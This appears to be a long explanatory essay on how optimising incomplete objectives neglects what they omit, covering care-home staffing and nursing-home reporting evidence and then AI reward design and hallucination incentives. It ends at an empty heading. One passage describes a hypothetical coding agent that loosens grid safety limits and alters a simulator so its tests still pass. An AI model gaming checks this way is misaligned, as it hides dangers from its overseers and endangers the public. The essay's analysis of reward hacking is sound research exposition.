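Suits over individual injuries can address needs that the form missed. If a resident wanders outside and is hurt, her family can argue that the home should have known she needed watching, whatever the form said. *Heredia* excluded such injuries, and the *Stiner* settlement left residents free to sue over them separately. But these suits come after the harm, and they work best when there is a specific event to investigate, such as a fall or a death. Loneliness seldom leads to an event that a lawyer can point to, so it is harder to sue over.

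Witnesses can also describe what no form covers. The request for class certification in *Stiner* included 82 statements from people who lived in Brookdale's homes or had seen conditions there, according to Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld's *Update on Stiner v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc*. A relative could say, for example, that her mother sat alone every afternoon. Flores and Schroyer could not have included that in their calculations unless companionship was among the services Brookdale had listed for the mother.

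## Why does optimising take from what the objective omits?

An operator can supply all the care it has assessed and still take time away from everything else.

Suppose that a care home has 100 staff hours a day. Staff spend m hours on measured care, such as washing and meals, and u hours on unmeasured care, such as company. Residents' welfare is

√m + √u.

Because of the square roots, the first hours of each kind add the most welfare. The first hour of company adds 1 to welfare, and the hundredth would add only 0.05. The home starts with 36 measured hours and 64 unmeasured hours, so welfare is 6 + 8 = 14.

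If the operator keeps all 100 hours but judges managers only on measured care, the managers will move hours from company to washing and meals. Another operator might want to spend as little as possible while still covering 36 hours of measured care. The table shows welfare in both cases.

| What the operator does | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36 | 64 | 14.00 |
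| Moves hours | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Moves hours | 64 | 36 | 14.00 |
| Moves hours | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| Moves hours | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Cuts hours | 36 | 0 | 6.00 |

Moving hours from unmeasured to measured care helps slightly at first, because the home was a little short of measured care. Welfare peaks when the two kinds of care get equal hours and falls back to 14 when measured care reaches 64 hours. Each further hour moved lowers welfare by more than the one before. Cutting hours, by contrast, harms residents from the first hour.

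A staffing tool resembles the second case. An operator who staffs only to the tool's number has no reason to keep the other 64 hours. The example is exaggerated, since most tools add some time for work they do not list. If the tool added an eighth, the home would get 40.5 hours, and if 4.5 of those went to company, welfare would be 8.1.

### The exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a world with L attributes, each of which people want more of. A resource constraint limits how much of all the attributes there can be at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that rises with each of them. An optimiser then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy.

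Their Theorem 1 is the result that omitted attributes end at their lower bounds if this process settles. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the process has settled, but some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce that attribute slightly. Every attribute uses resources, so this frees some.
3. Use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.
4. The proxy rises with the gain and ignores the loss, so its value is now higher. The process had therefore not settled, which contradicts the first step.

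In the care home, as long as one hour of company remains, a manager can raise the score by moving it to washing.

The theorem also covers the operator who cuts staff. Treat saved hours as a third attribute, so that

m + u + saved hours = 100,

and let the proxy include only the saving. The requirement to cover measured care gives m a lower bound of 36, and company has a lower bound of 0. Both fall to their bounds, which leaves 36 hours of measured care, no company and 64 hours saved. For this operator measured care isn't a goal either. The tool's number protects it from further cuts, and nothing protects company.

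Theorem 1 does not imply that anybody ends up worse off. If an hour of measured care did twice as much good as an hour of company, however much of each there was, it would be right to move every hour from company to measured care. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example of this kind, in which the proxy and true utility reach their maximum at the same point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. With diminishing returns, sensitivity falls as staff spend more hours on an attribute and rises as they spend fewer. At the start, an extra hour adds about 0.083 to welfare if staff spend it on measured care, such as washing, and 0.063 if they spend it on company, which is unmeasured. When staff spend 90 hours on measured care and 10 on company, the figures are 0.053 and 0.158. An extra hour of company then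 adds about three times as much to welfare as an extra hour of measured care, but the score still counts only measured care.

The same pattern appears in their example of software that recommends posts and videos. Advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being share limited space and attention, which the model represents by requiring that their squares add up to no more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. Total utility is then 16. As the software optimises revenue and engagement, utility can climb as high as 20, with all four at 5. But it ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

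Including company in the score might not be enough to protect it. Suppose the score is 2m + u, so an hour of company counts half as much as an hour of measured care. Managers who can move hours from company to measured care will still choose 100 hours of measured care and 0 of company, because each hour they move raises the score by 1. When managers divide a fixed number of hours, a low weight can have the same effect as a weight of zero.

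*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a more general version. If no attribute of a state can rise without another falling, then some proxy that rises with every attribute has its maximum there, however little people like that state. The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose learned objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. It might trade them off so badly that it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The proof shows that such proxies exist but doesn't estimate how likely a designer is to end up with one.

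### How bad the loss can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns the size of the loss and depends on a condition called compactness. The condition applies, for every level of utility, to the set of states that reach that level and that the resource constraint allows, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Compactness means, roughly, that if you go far enough in any direction from these states, you reach one that is either unaffordable or below that level of utility.

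If this is true for every level, only the lower bounds limit the damage. For any level of utility, however terrible, optimising the proxy will eventually take utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse of the theorem also holds, so without compactness there is at least one incomplete proxy that an optimiser could pursue without such a loss.

Neth has an example that makes the role of the lower bounds easy to see. Utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y. The constraint is

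2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and neither attribute can be negative. The best affordable state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall any further. In Neth's words, "The lower bound rescues us."

If beauty can fall to −1, happiness ends at 4.29 and utility at 3.29, so people who started with 2 of each are also worse off. If beauty can fall to −10, utility ends at −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.33, so each further unit of beauty the optimiser gives up lowers utility by almost one unit.

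In a care home, the lower bound on how well a need is met differs from need to need. The worst case is that nobody ever sits with a resident if a tool omits company, or that she walks out of the building and dies if it omits supervision at night. A relative who visits every afternoon raises the lower bound on company, as would a rule requiring somebody to sit with her. The number of needs missing from a tool is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do.

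Theorem 2 does not apply to the home with 100 hours, because welfare there cannot fall below zero. Neth shows that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and objects that requiring it excludes reasonable ways of valuing outcomes. The objection seems right, since residents whose welfare falls from 14 to 6 have lost a great deal, even though their welfare has a lower limit.

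Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The care home meets the condition, because welfare without any company is at most 10 and the home starts at 14. A manager could check a real need in the same way, by asking whether residents would be worse off than they are now if staff spent no time on it and gave that time to other care.

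Neth also compares the loss from a proxy with the resources needed to measure what people value. In the care home, moving every hour to measured care leaves welfare 4.14 below its maximum. The home could spend 50 of its 100 hours finding out what residents need, divide the other 50 evenly between the two kinds of care, and still reach a welfare of 10, the same as with the proxy. This comparison counts only residents' welfare, so an operator who keeps the wages for 64 saved hours may reach a different conclusion.

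### Paying people for part of their work

Economists studied this problem in human workers long before it came up in AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who values two tasks but can measure only one. The worker decides how much effort to put into each. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

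α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly extra effort on each task gets harder for the worker as she does more of it. C₁₂ shows how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

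With perfect measurement, σ² is zero and the denominator equals 1. Let B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and C₂₂ = 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 10, the full value of the measured work. If each task leaves less energy for the other and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 6. If each makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, it rises to 14. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the standard terms, "substitutes" for tasks that compete for effort and "complements" for tasks that make each other easier.

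Even a perfect measure of one task does not justify a strong bonus for it, because the employer also has to consider what else the worker does and whether the tasks compete.

The extreme case is a worker who can switch effort freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The client can check whether the work is finished on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and will divide those hours as the client asks. If the client offers any bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into that. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case, even if the builder does not mind risk.

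Payroll hours are easy to measure, but the time a carer spends calming someone is not. Former Brookdale employees say there was a bonus penalty for exceeding the algorithm's staffing. If they are right, the model suggests that the company should have weakened or dropped the penalty, however accurate its payroll figures were.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, with the evaluation of an AI system in place of the bonus. The analogy is imperfect because AI training has no equivalent of a fixed wage. A model learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. The closest equivalent to the hours the builder works willingly is probably the useful behaviour a language model has learned before reward training begins.

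### Very capable optimisers

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable AI agent to pursue. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Here, a catastrophe means an expected result below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the result from an agent that knows nothing about the world or what its designer wants, such as a robot with an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result from an agent that understands the world extremely well and pursues a random goal. It might rearrange the world into something that no longer supports people.

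Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about the designer's real preferences:

information ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the random-goal baseline, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. That outcome may be impossible in the agent's world, so the designer needs a list of about 1/p alternatives.

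Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. No designer could supply that much. But these figures do not come from the theorem, and other inputs give much smaller ones. Suppose the best possible outcome scores 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the random-goal baseline, including an allowance for its variation, is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photos. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or particular outcomes are far harder to attain. That may be true for an agent that can reach very strange states of the world, but nobody has measured it.

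The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the requirement could stay just as large. But the groups are still independent of each other, and human preferences have more structure than that. For example, a person who asks an agent to keep everyone alive rules out a vast number of outcomes in one sentence.

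Their example of a coding agent is closer to the care home case. An electricity company rewards the agent for keeping outages low and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reward omits the safety margin, and the agent uses up that margin to reduce the outage count, which creates a serious risk of a huge blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that made random changes would struggle to get even one change accepted. The company could correct this reward once somebody noticed the problem, but it could not list every such problem in advance.

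An objective can also fail by rewarding a means to the goal, even if it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the reward is correct except that an intermediate step earns one twentieth as much as the real goal. After reaching the real goal, the agent must wait a very long time, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They leave open what happens with many current systems, which developers stop training early and deploy unchanged. Such a system does not explicitly maximise anything while people use it, although it might behave as if it did.

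### When omitted needs survive

The exchange argument requires that cutting unmeasured care frees time for something else. This is often false in a care home, because staff talk to residents while they wash and dress them. Suppose that every hour of measured care includes 20 minutes of company. The home then starts with 36 measured hours and the equivalent of 76 hours of company, and welfare is 14.7. If managers move all the separate company time to measured care, welfare rises to 15.8, almost exactly its maximum, so the proxy is now a good one for managers who move hours.

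The objective is still a bad guide for an operator who cuts hours. With 36 measured hours and the 12 hours of company that come with them, welfare is 9.5, which is better than 6 but far below 14.7. Those hours of company might not last. If talking slows down a wash and the carer has 20 minutes for each one, talking and washing compete for time again.

Carers also have preferences, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some of their work and will do it without a bonus, so an employer who pays a fixed wage can still get unmeasured work done. In their model of freely interchangeable effort, workers do not mind which task they do, so even a tiny bonus makes them put all their effort into the measured one. It would take a larger bonus to sway a carer who would much rather sit with a frightened resident than finish the laundry.

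Goodwill can't replace the lost hours, but it can lead staff to use the remaining hours better. If carers in the home with 36 hours use six of them to keep residents company, welfare rises from 6 to 7.9. But they then miss the target for measured care by six hours, and their manager sees only that shortfall.

Weak optimisation can be better than none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Theorem 3 that raising a proxy also raises true utility close to the starting point, provided that the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the optimiser takes from omitted attributes only when this benefits the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove something similar for AI agents. Under a mild condition, some objective combined with a suitable limit on the agent's capability beats the harmless baseline, however little information the designer can provide.

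In the care home, managers who moved two hours a year from keeping residents company to measured care would improve residents' lives for seven years. Welfare would then take another seven years to fall back to its starting level. Anyone who evaluated the policy after five years would recommend continuing it. Neth points out that the theorems describe where optimisation ends up, not how fast it gets there. If an operator cuts hours instead, residents get no such initial improvement, although cutting slowly does less harm in the meantime.

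Finally, the exchange argument depends on the assumption that more of what the proxy measures is always better. A staffing requirement is different, because a home that has covered its 36 hours gains nothing on the tool by providing a 37th. If nobody benefits from cutting the other 64 hours, they can stay, and staff can spend them keeping people company. A public ward that would lose any unspent budget at the end of the year has little reason to cut those hours, but an operator that keeps what it saves has a reason to cut them all.

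## Does unmeasured care suffer when measured care is rewarded?

If the exchange argument is right, rewarding one kind of care will take time away from other kinds. Governments have repeatedly changed which parts of nursing home care they report on publicly, pay for or require. Each change is a natural experiment that lets researchers compare homes before and after it, or affected homes with unaffected ones.

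In some workplaces, the unrewarded parts of a job do suffer when other parts are rewarded. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports an experiment in Chinese factories with 126 workers and more than 2,200 data points. Workers offered a bonus for quantity produced more, but the quality of their work, which earned no bonus, fell. It is hard to work faster on a production line without making more mistakes. The trade-off is less clear-cut in care, because a carer can sometimes do two useful things at once.

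### Report cards for nursing homes

In April 2002 CMS began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states. It extended this Nursing Home Quality Initiative to the whole country that November. The scores mostly covered physical problems, such as the share of residents with pressure sores or the share who spent most of their time in bed or a chair. Inspectors already checked about 190 aspects of each home, including dignity and social activities, but families found those results hard to compare. A home could now attract residents by improving a published score, and had less to gain from improving anything else.

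Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that they had cut staff or other resources that affect quality. The homes therefore resemble the operator who moves hours between kinds of care more than the one who cuts hours.

In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, Lu studied 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Lu compared the change in citations in the pilot states after April with the change over the same months in states without report cards. Inspectors issue a citation when a home falls below a minimum standard, so more citations mean worse care.

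| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| All citations per inspection | 6.7 | +1.24 |
| Citations for quality of life and administration | 4.5 | +1.03 |
| Citations for unreported aspects of quality of care | 1.1 | −0.01 |

Two of the five published scores that Lu examined improved by about one percentage point each: the share of residents who had lost control of their bladder or bowels and the share confined to a bed or chair. The other three showed no clear change.

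Unreported clinical care did not get worse. Lu suggests that two effects cancelled out. Some unreported care competes with reported care for nurses' time, but some of it improves through the same work. A carer who gets a resident out of bed to improve a published score may also notice that the resident has not been drinking. An afternoon of music is less likely to benefit from work on reported care, and it takes up staff time.

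The size of the effect is uncertain. Among for-profit homes, average citations rose from 6.84 to 6.98 in the pilot states and fell from 7.23 to 6.96 elsewhere. The difference between those changes is

0.14 − (−0.27) = 0.41 citations,

about a third of the estimate that Lu reached after adjusting for the homes' characteristics and for differences between states in each quarter. Most of the 0.41 comes from improvement in the other states. There were only six pilot states, so stricter inspectors in one or two of them could also have produced part of the result.

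The category that got worse is also broad. It includes dignity, activities and social services, but also clean linen, garbage disposal and residents' mail, so we can't tell from one more citation whether residents had less company.

Inspections may also make everyday care look better than it is. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection, but that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. A home could therefore neglect social activities for most of the year without a citation. This wouldn't necessarily bias a comparison between states, since homes everywhere prepare for inspectors.

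Lu mainly wanted to know whether nonprofit homes behave differently. They too received more citations after the scheme began. Their estimated increase was about 0.4 citations smaller than in for-profit homes, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 smaller to 1.0 larger. This suggests that homes can shift effort towards published scores without a profit motive, although the estimate is too imprecise to show that both kinds of home do so equally. Nonprofits that relied more on donations had larger increases in citations, perhaps because donors look at published scores too.

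### When unreported care improved

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, found more hopeful results for the same policy. Both reported and unreported care improved overall after it began. Unreported care improved most in homes whose published scores were high or had risen a lot, but stayed the same or got worse in low-scoring homes.

This is a case of spillover, in which effort on a measured task improves an unmeasured one. Nurses trained to assess pain, for example, may also become better at spotting infections. The pattern could also have a simpler cause, since a home that hires a good manager will probably improve at many things, whether or not the results are published.

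The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they used different measures of unreported care. Werner and colleagues used clinical measures from residents' assessments, while the increase in citations that Lu found was in quality of life and administration. Lu found no decline in the unreported clinical category either. Clinical tasks often share staff, skills and routines with the tasks behind the published scores, so one would expect spillovers there.

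The studies also cover different periods. Lu looked at the first few months, when a home could do little except redirect the staff it already had. Over several years a home can train people, change its routines or hire. But every state had report cards after November 2002, so in a longer study it is harder to separate the effect of the scheme from other reasons why care was improving.

*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* used small homes, whose scores CMS did not publish, as the comparison group. It studied patients who came from hospital to recover between 1999 and 2005. Two of the three reported measures improved. An unreported measure, the rate at which patients returned to hospital within 30 days for reasons that better care might have prevented, did not significantly improve and in some cases rose. Returns to hospital depend on many parts of a patient's care, so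 one would expect them to fall if homes had improved in general.

The report cards may also have been too weak a reward to change much. A home that is always full has little to gain from a better score, so it has little reason to take time from anything else to get one. *Does Information Matter*, which also used the pilot states, found that the scheme was generally unrelated to the quality of homes or the number of people choosing them, although homes facing more competition improved more than others. Lu, by contrast, found that demand had become sensitive to the published scores.

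### Medicare stops paying for therapy by the minute

In October 2019 Medicare made the opposite kind of change. For two decades it had paid homes more for patients who received more physical, occupational or speech therapy. The share of days in payment groups for intensive therapy rose from 29% in 2002 to 82% in 2015. The new system pays according to the patient's condition. Homes still record therapy minutes, but these now have zero weight in the payment.

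*Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (Rahman, White and colleagues, 2022) studied 201,084 patients who entered nursing homes with a hip fracture, because nearly all such patients need therapy, whatever the payment system. The study looked for a sudden jump in treatment or outcomes among patients admitted just after the payment change, allowing for longer-term trends and the time of year.

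Before the change, weekly therapy totals clustered just above 500 and 720 minutes, the thresholds for higher payment. More than half of patients received just enough to reach the top group. Afterwards the clusters disappeared, and the totals formed a smooth curve that peaked between 450 and 500 minutes. Average therapy in the first week fell from 97 minutes a day to 81. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the policy accounted for about 12 minutes of that drop, a cut of 13%.

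The outcomes that Rahman and colleagues tracked hardly changed. The share of patients who went back to hospital within 40 days rose by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, and scores for basic abilities such as dressing changed by 0.04 on a 28-point scale. The researchers conclude that homes had been giving therapy of little clinical benefit, and that the new system reduced therapy to about the right amount.

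This seems plausible because the clusters matched the payment thresholds so closely. The old system probably led homes to spend time on therapy that patients could have used better in other ways. But the estimate for hospital returns is also consistent with an increase of two patients in every hundred, which would matter a great deal to those patients. The saved time may not have gone to other care, since earlier research found that homes had modestly reduced their therapy staff.

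The study's outcome measures could also have missed a real loss. Individual therapy fell by about 16 minutes a day, while group sessions grew by less than four. For some patients, an individual session may be the only time in the day when a staff member gives them undivided attention. A patient who loses that time may still walk as well as before and stay out of hospital, and so count as unharmed on all the study's measures.

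At the same time, homes began to record more of what Medicare now paid for. The share of hip fracture patients with recorded shortness of breath rose from 11% to 18%, although their average age and physical abilities stayed about the same. Some homes may have accepted sicker patients, and some may have started to note conditions they used to ignore.

A much larger study is less reassuring about the lost therapy. Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues (2026), in *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes*, analysed 3.5 million stays from January 2018 to September 2021. Average therapy fell from 122 minutes per day of treatment to 97 after the payment change, and to 88 during the pandemic. Their main outcome was successful discharge, meaning that the patient went home, survived the next 30 days, and stayed out of hospitals and nursing homes during that time.

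Successful discharges rose by 1.0 percentage point after the payment change. Prusynski and colleagues then estimated how much of the change went through therapy. They multiplied the fall in therapy minutes by the association between minutes and successful discharge, and treated the rest as the effect of everything else:

total change = change through less therapy + all other changes

1.0 = −4.3 + 5.3.

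On this estimate, the loss of therapy did considerable harm, but other improvements hid it. By the same calculation, the share of patients who returned to hospital rose 2.7 points because of reduced therapy and fell 2.9 points because of everything else, so cutting therapy would look harmless from the totals alone.

Patients who are recovering well can manage longer therapy sessions, and they are also more likely to go home. Prusynski and colleagues adjusted for patients' diagnoses, physical abilities and much else, but records rarely capture everything a therapist sees. If some of this difference remains after these adjustments, the estimate exaggerates the harm from lost therapy. It also exaggerates the other improvements by the same amount, because the two must add up to 1.0. An improvement of 5.3 points from other causes is surprisingly large, and the researchers say it may partly reflect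 differences they could not measure.

The reward clearly changed how much therapy patients received. Whether we conclude that this left them worse off depends mostly on how much we trust the adjustments.

### Australia counts care minutes

Australia has tried a more direct approach. Since October 2023, its homes have had to provide an average of 200 minutes of care per resident per day, including 40 from registered nurses, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot of the Aged Care Sector* (2025). The requirement rose to 215 minutes in October 2024, with 44 from registered nurses. Only nursing and personal care count towards it, not time with a physiotherapist or an activities officer, so a home can get closer to its target by replacing an activities officer with a carer.

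The Weekly Source's *Inside the latest numbers on Australia's residential aged care sector* reported that counted care rose by 11.16 minutes in a year, to 218.87 minutes per resident per day, by the final quarter of 2024–25. This increase amounts to more than 18 extra hours of care a day in a home with 100 residents. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Care minutes in residential aged care* (2026) reported an average of about 221 minutes for January to March 2026, when 1,629 of 2,560 homes (64%) met both targets.

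More aged care homes met their care minutes targets shortly before the targets began to affect their income. Egan (2026), in *Two months from penalties, 1,000 aged care homes non-compliant over care minutes*, reported that 60% of homes met both targets in the September 2025 quarter, up from 44% a year earlier. Penalties for metropolitan homes were due to start on 1 April 2026.

It is less clear what, if anything, the extra minutes replaced. Unlike the imagined home with a fixed 100 staff hours, Australian homes could hire more staff and pay for them out of profits or public money. Operating profit fell by 2.19 Australian dollars per resident per day over the year as more homes met the targets. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reported that the government also raised the base price it pays for care from $282.44 a day in March 2025 to $295.64 that October. So at least some of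 the new care probably added to existing care rather than replacing it.

Monthly figures provide limited evidence about activities. HelloCare's *Aged care room prices climb 12%, while care minutes ease in December* (2026) reports data from Mirus Australia, a company that supplies services to aged care homes. In the Mirus data, total care minutes fell slightly between November and December 2025, from 237.95 to 236.36. Minutes from registered nurses, enrolled nurses and care assistants all fell, while time from allied health staff (such as physiotherapists) and activities officers rose.

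A simple trade-off would predict the opposite, but this is very weak evidence against one. Homes hold Christmas parties in December, and one month of data cannot show how activities changed after the targets began in 2023. The homes in the data also reported about 15 minutes more care than the national average, so they may be unusually well staffed or count minutes differently.

A national average could also hide a trade-off. If well-funded homes hired both carers and activities officers while poorer homes replaced activities officers with carers, the average time for activities might not change. A better test would be to check whether the homes that added the most counted minutes also lost the most time for activities and allied health. The Office of Impact Analysis (2025), which reviews the expected effects of Australian government policies, said that an evaluation of the care minutes rules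 would begin in early 2026.

Even that test would depend on how homes label their staff. If a home gives its activities officer some personal care duties and a new job title, her hours may start to count as care minutes. The records would then show more care and fewer activities, though residents might spend their afternoons as before. If a home instead keeps her job title but fills her day with other work, the records would show the same activity hours even though residents might get fewer activities. The government was worried enough about inaccurate reporting to plan extra checks when it linked funding to the targets.

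### What decides the direction

Unmeasured care is most likely to fall when it needs the same staff hours as rewarded care, the reward is strong enough to change what the home does, and the home cannot easily add staff. Lu's results for quality of life fit this pattern, although the estimate is uncertain. The drop in therapy after 2019 shows how quickly homes can reduce a service once providing it no longer earns them extra money.

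Unmeasured care can hold steady when the same work serves both measured and unmeasured care, as unreported clinical care did in Lu's study. It can also hold steady because the reward is too weak to change anyone's behaviour, which may have happened in homes with few competitors.

Unmeasured care probably improves only if homes raise their scores by getting better at their work. Better training and supervision, for example, can also help residents in ways that aren't scored. Werner and colleagues found the largest gains in homes that already scored well or were improving quickly, which may have had managers and staff with spare capacity. A struggling home can instead try to raise its score by taking time away from unmeasured care.

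All of this evidence is limited to losses in things that somebody measured. Lu could count failures in social activities because inspectors had a code for them, and researchers could follow therapy after Medicare stopped rewarding it because homes still had to record the minutes. In the terms used for staffing tools, these studies cover unweighted care and provide no direct evidence about unrecorded needs. Unrecorded needs could well fare worse, since a home that neglects them does not risk a citation.

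Measuring total staff time partly gets around this problem. Suppose a home has the same staff as last year, but rewarded care now takes ten more minutes per resident each day. Unless the staff have become faster or had time to spare, they must be spending ten minutes less per resident on something else. This comparison can reveal a loss that no form records, but it can't show what was lost, which could be conversation with residents or unnecessary paperwork.

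## Do AI systems neglect what their reward leaves out?

AI developers can train copies of the same model on different rewards and compare how the copies behave, an experiment that nobody could run in a care home. Experiments published in 2026 show that models lose some qualities that their reward leaves out, and that longer training on a flawed reward can make the losses worse. But a language model learns a great deal before anyone rewards it. This earlier learning helps protect some unrewarded qualities, whereas a staffing tool has nothing similar to protect company and conversation.

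### How developers build a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Developers then train it to imitate good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model's answers to prompts are the actions that earn a reward.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company tries to reward ChatGPT for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, follow its published rules for its models, and are liked by users. OpenAI combines several scores, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

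Some scores come from people, who typically compare two answers and pick the better one. Because people cannot rate millions of answers, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Raters can mark an answer down for anything they notice, including rudeness that nobody told them to look for, but not for a false date they have no time to check or advice that will turn out badly in a month.

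Automatic checks are narrower. For a programming task, the check is often a set of tests that run the model's code. Code that passes them earns the full reward even if it is unreadable or breaks a feature that no test covers.

Developers also use AI models as graders, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and

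reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

A rubric can also list faults, and an answer earns the weight of each fault it avoids. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches lists no faults and has three criteria: naming the likely cause (weight 5), explaining when to see a doctor (3) and mentioning a common side effect of painkillers (2). An answer that meets the first two earns 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If it also invents a dangerous drug interaction, it still earns 0.8, because no criterion covers invented facts. Similarly, a task-time staffing tool gives no weight to keeping people company.

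### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this persists partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, knows 60 of the answers, and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" 40 times, it scores 60. If it guesses instead, on average it scores 70 and gives 30 false answers. The grader can easily tell a false answer from "I don't know" but gives both zero points, so the harm from a false answer is like a need given zero weight.

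Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, so the cautious model still scores 60 and the guesser drops to 70 − 30 = 40. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

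Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still have scored lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood.

These tests are exams, not training rewards, which weakens the argument. A company could penalise wrong answers in training even if no public exam did. Kalai and colleagues think developers optimise for the exams because leaderboards depend on them. This is plausible, but their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much of the guessing this optimisation causes.

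The errors begin in pretraining, before any grading. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a pretrained model can only memorize it. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a pretrained model whose confidence matches its accuracy should get about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Reinforcement learning could correct this by rewarding the model for answering "I don't know", but it can also make the errors worse.

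An older result, from tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that OpenAI published in 2023, points in that direction. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence in an answer closely matched how often the answer was right. Afterwards the match was much worse, so training on a reward had damaged something useful that the model learned in pretraining. However, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that training after pretraining reduces hallucination, but makes confidence a less reliable guide.

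### How often current models guess

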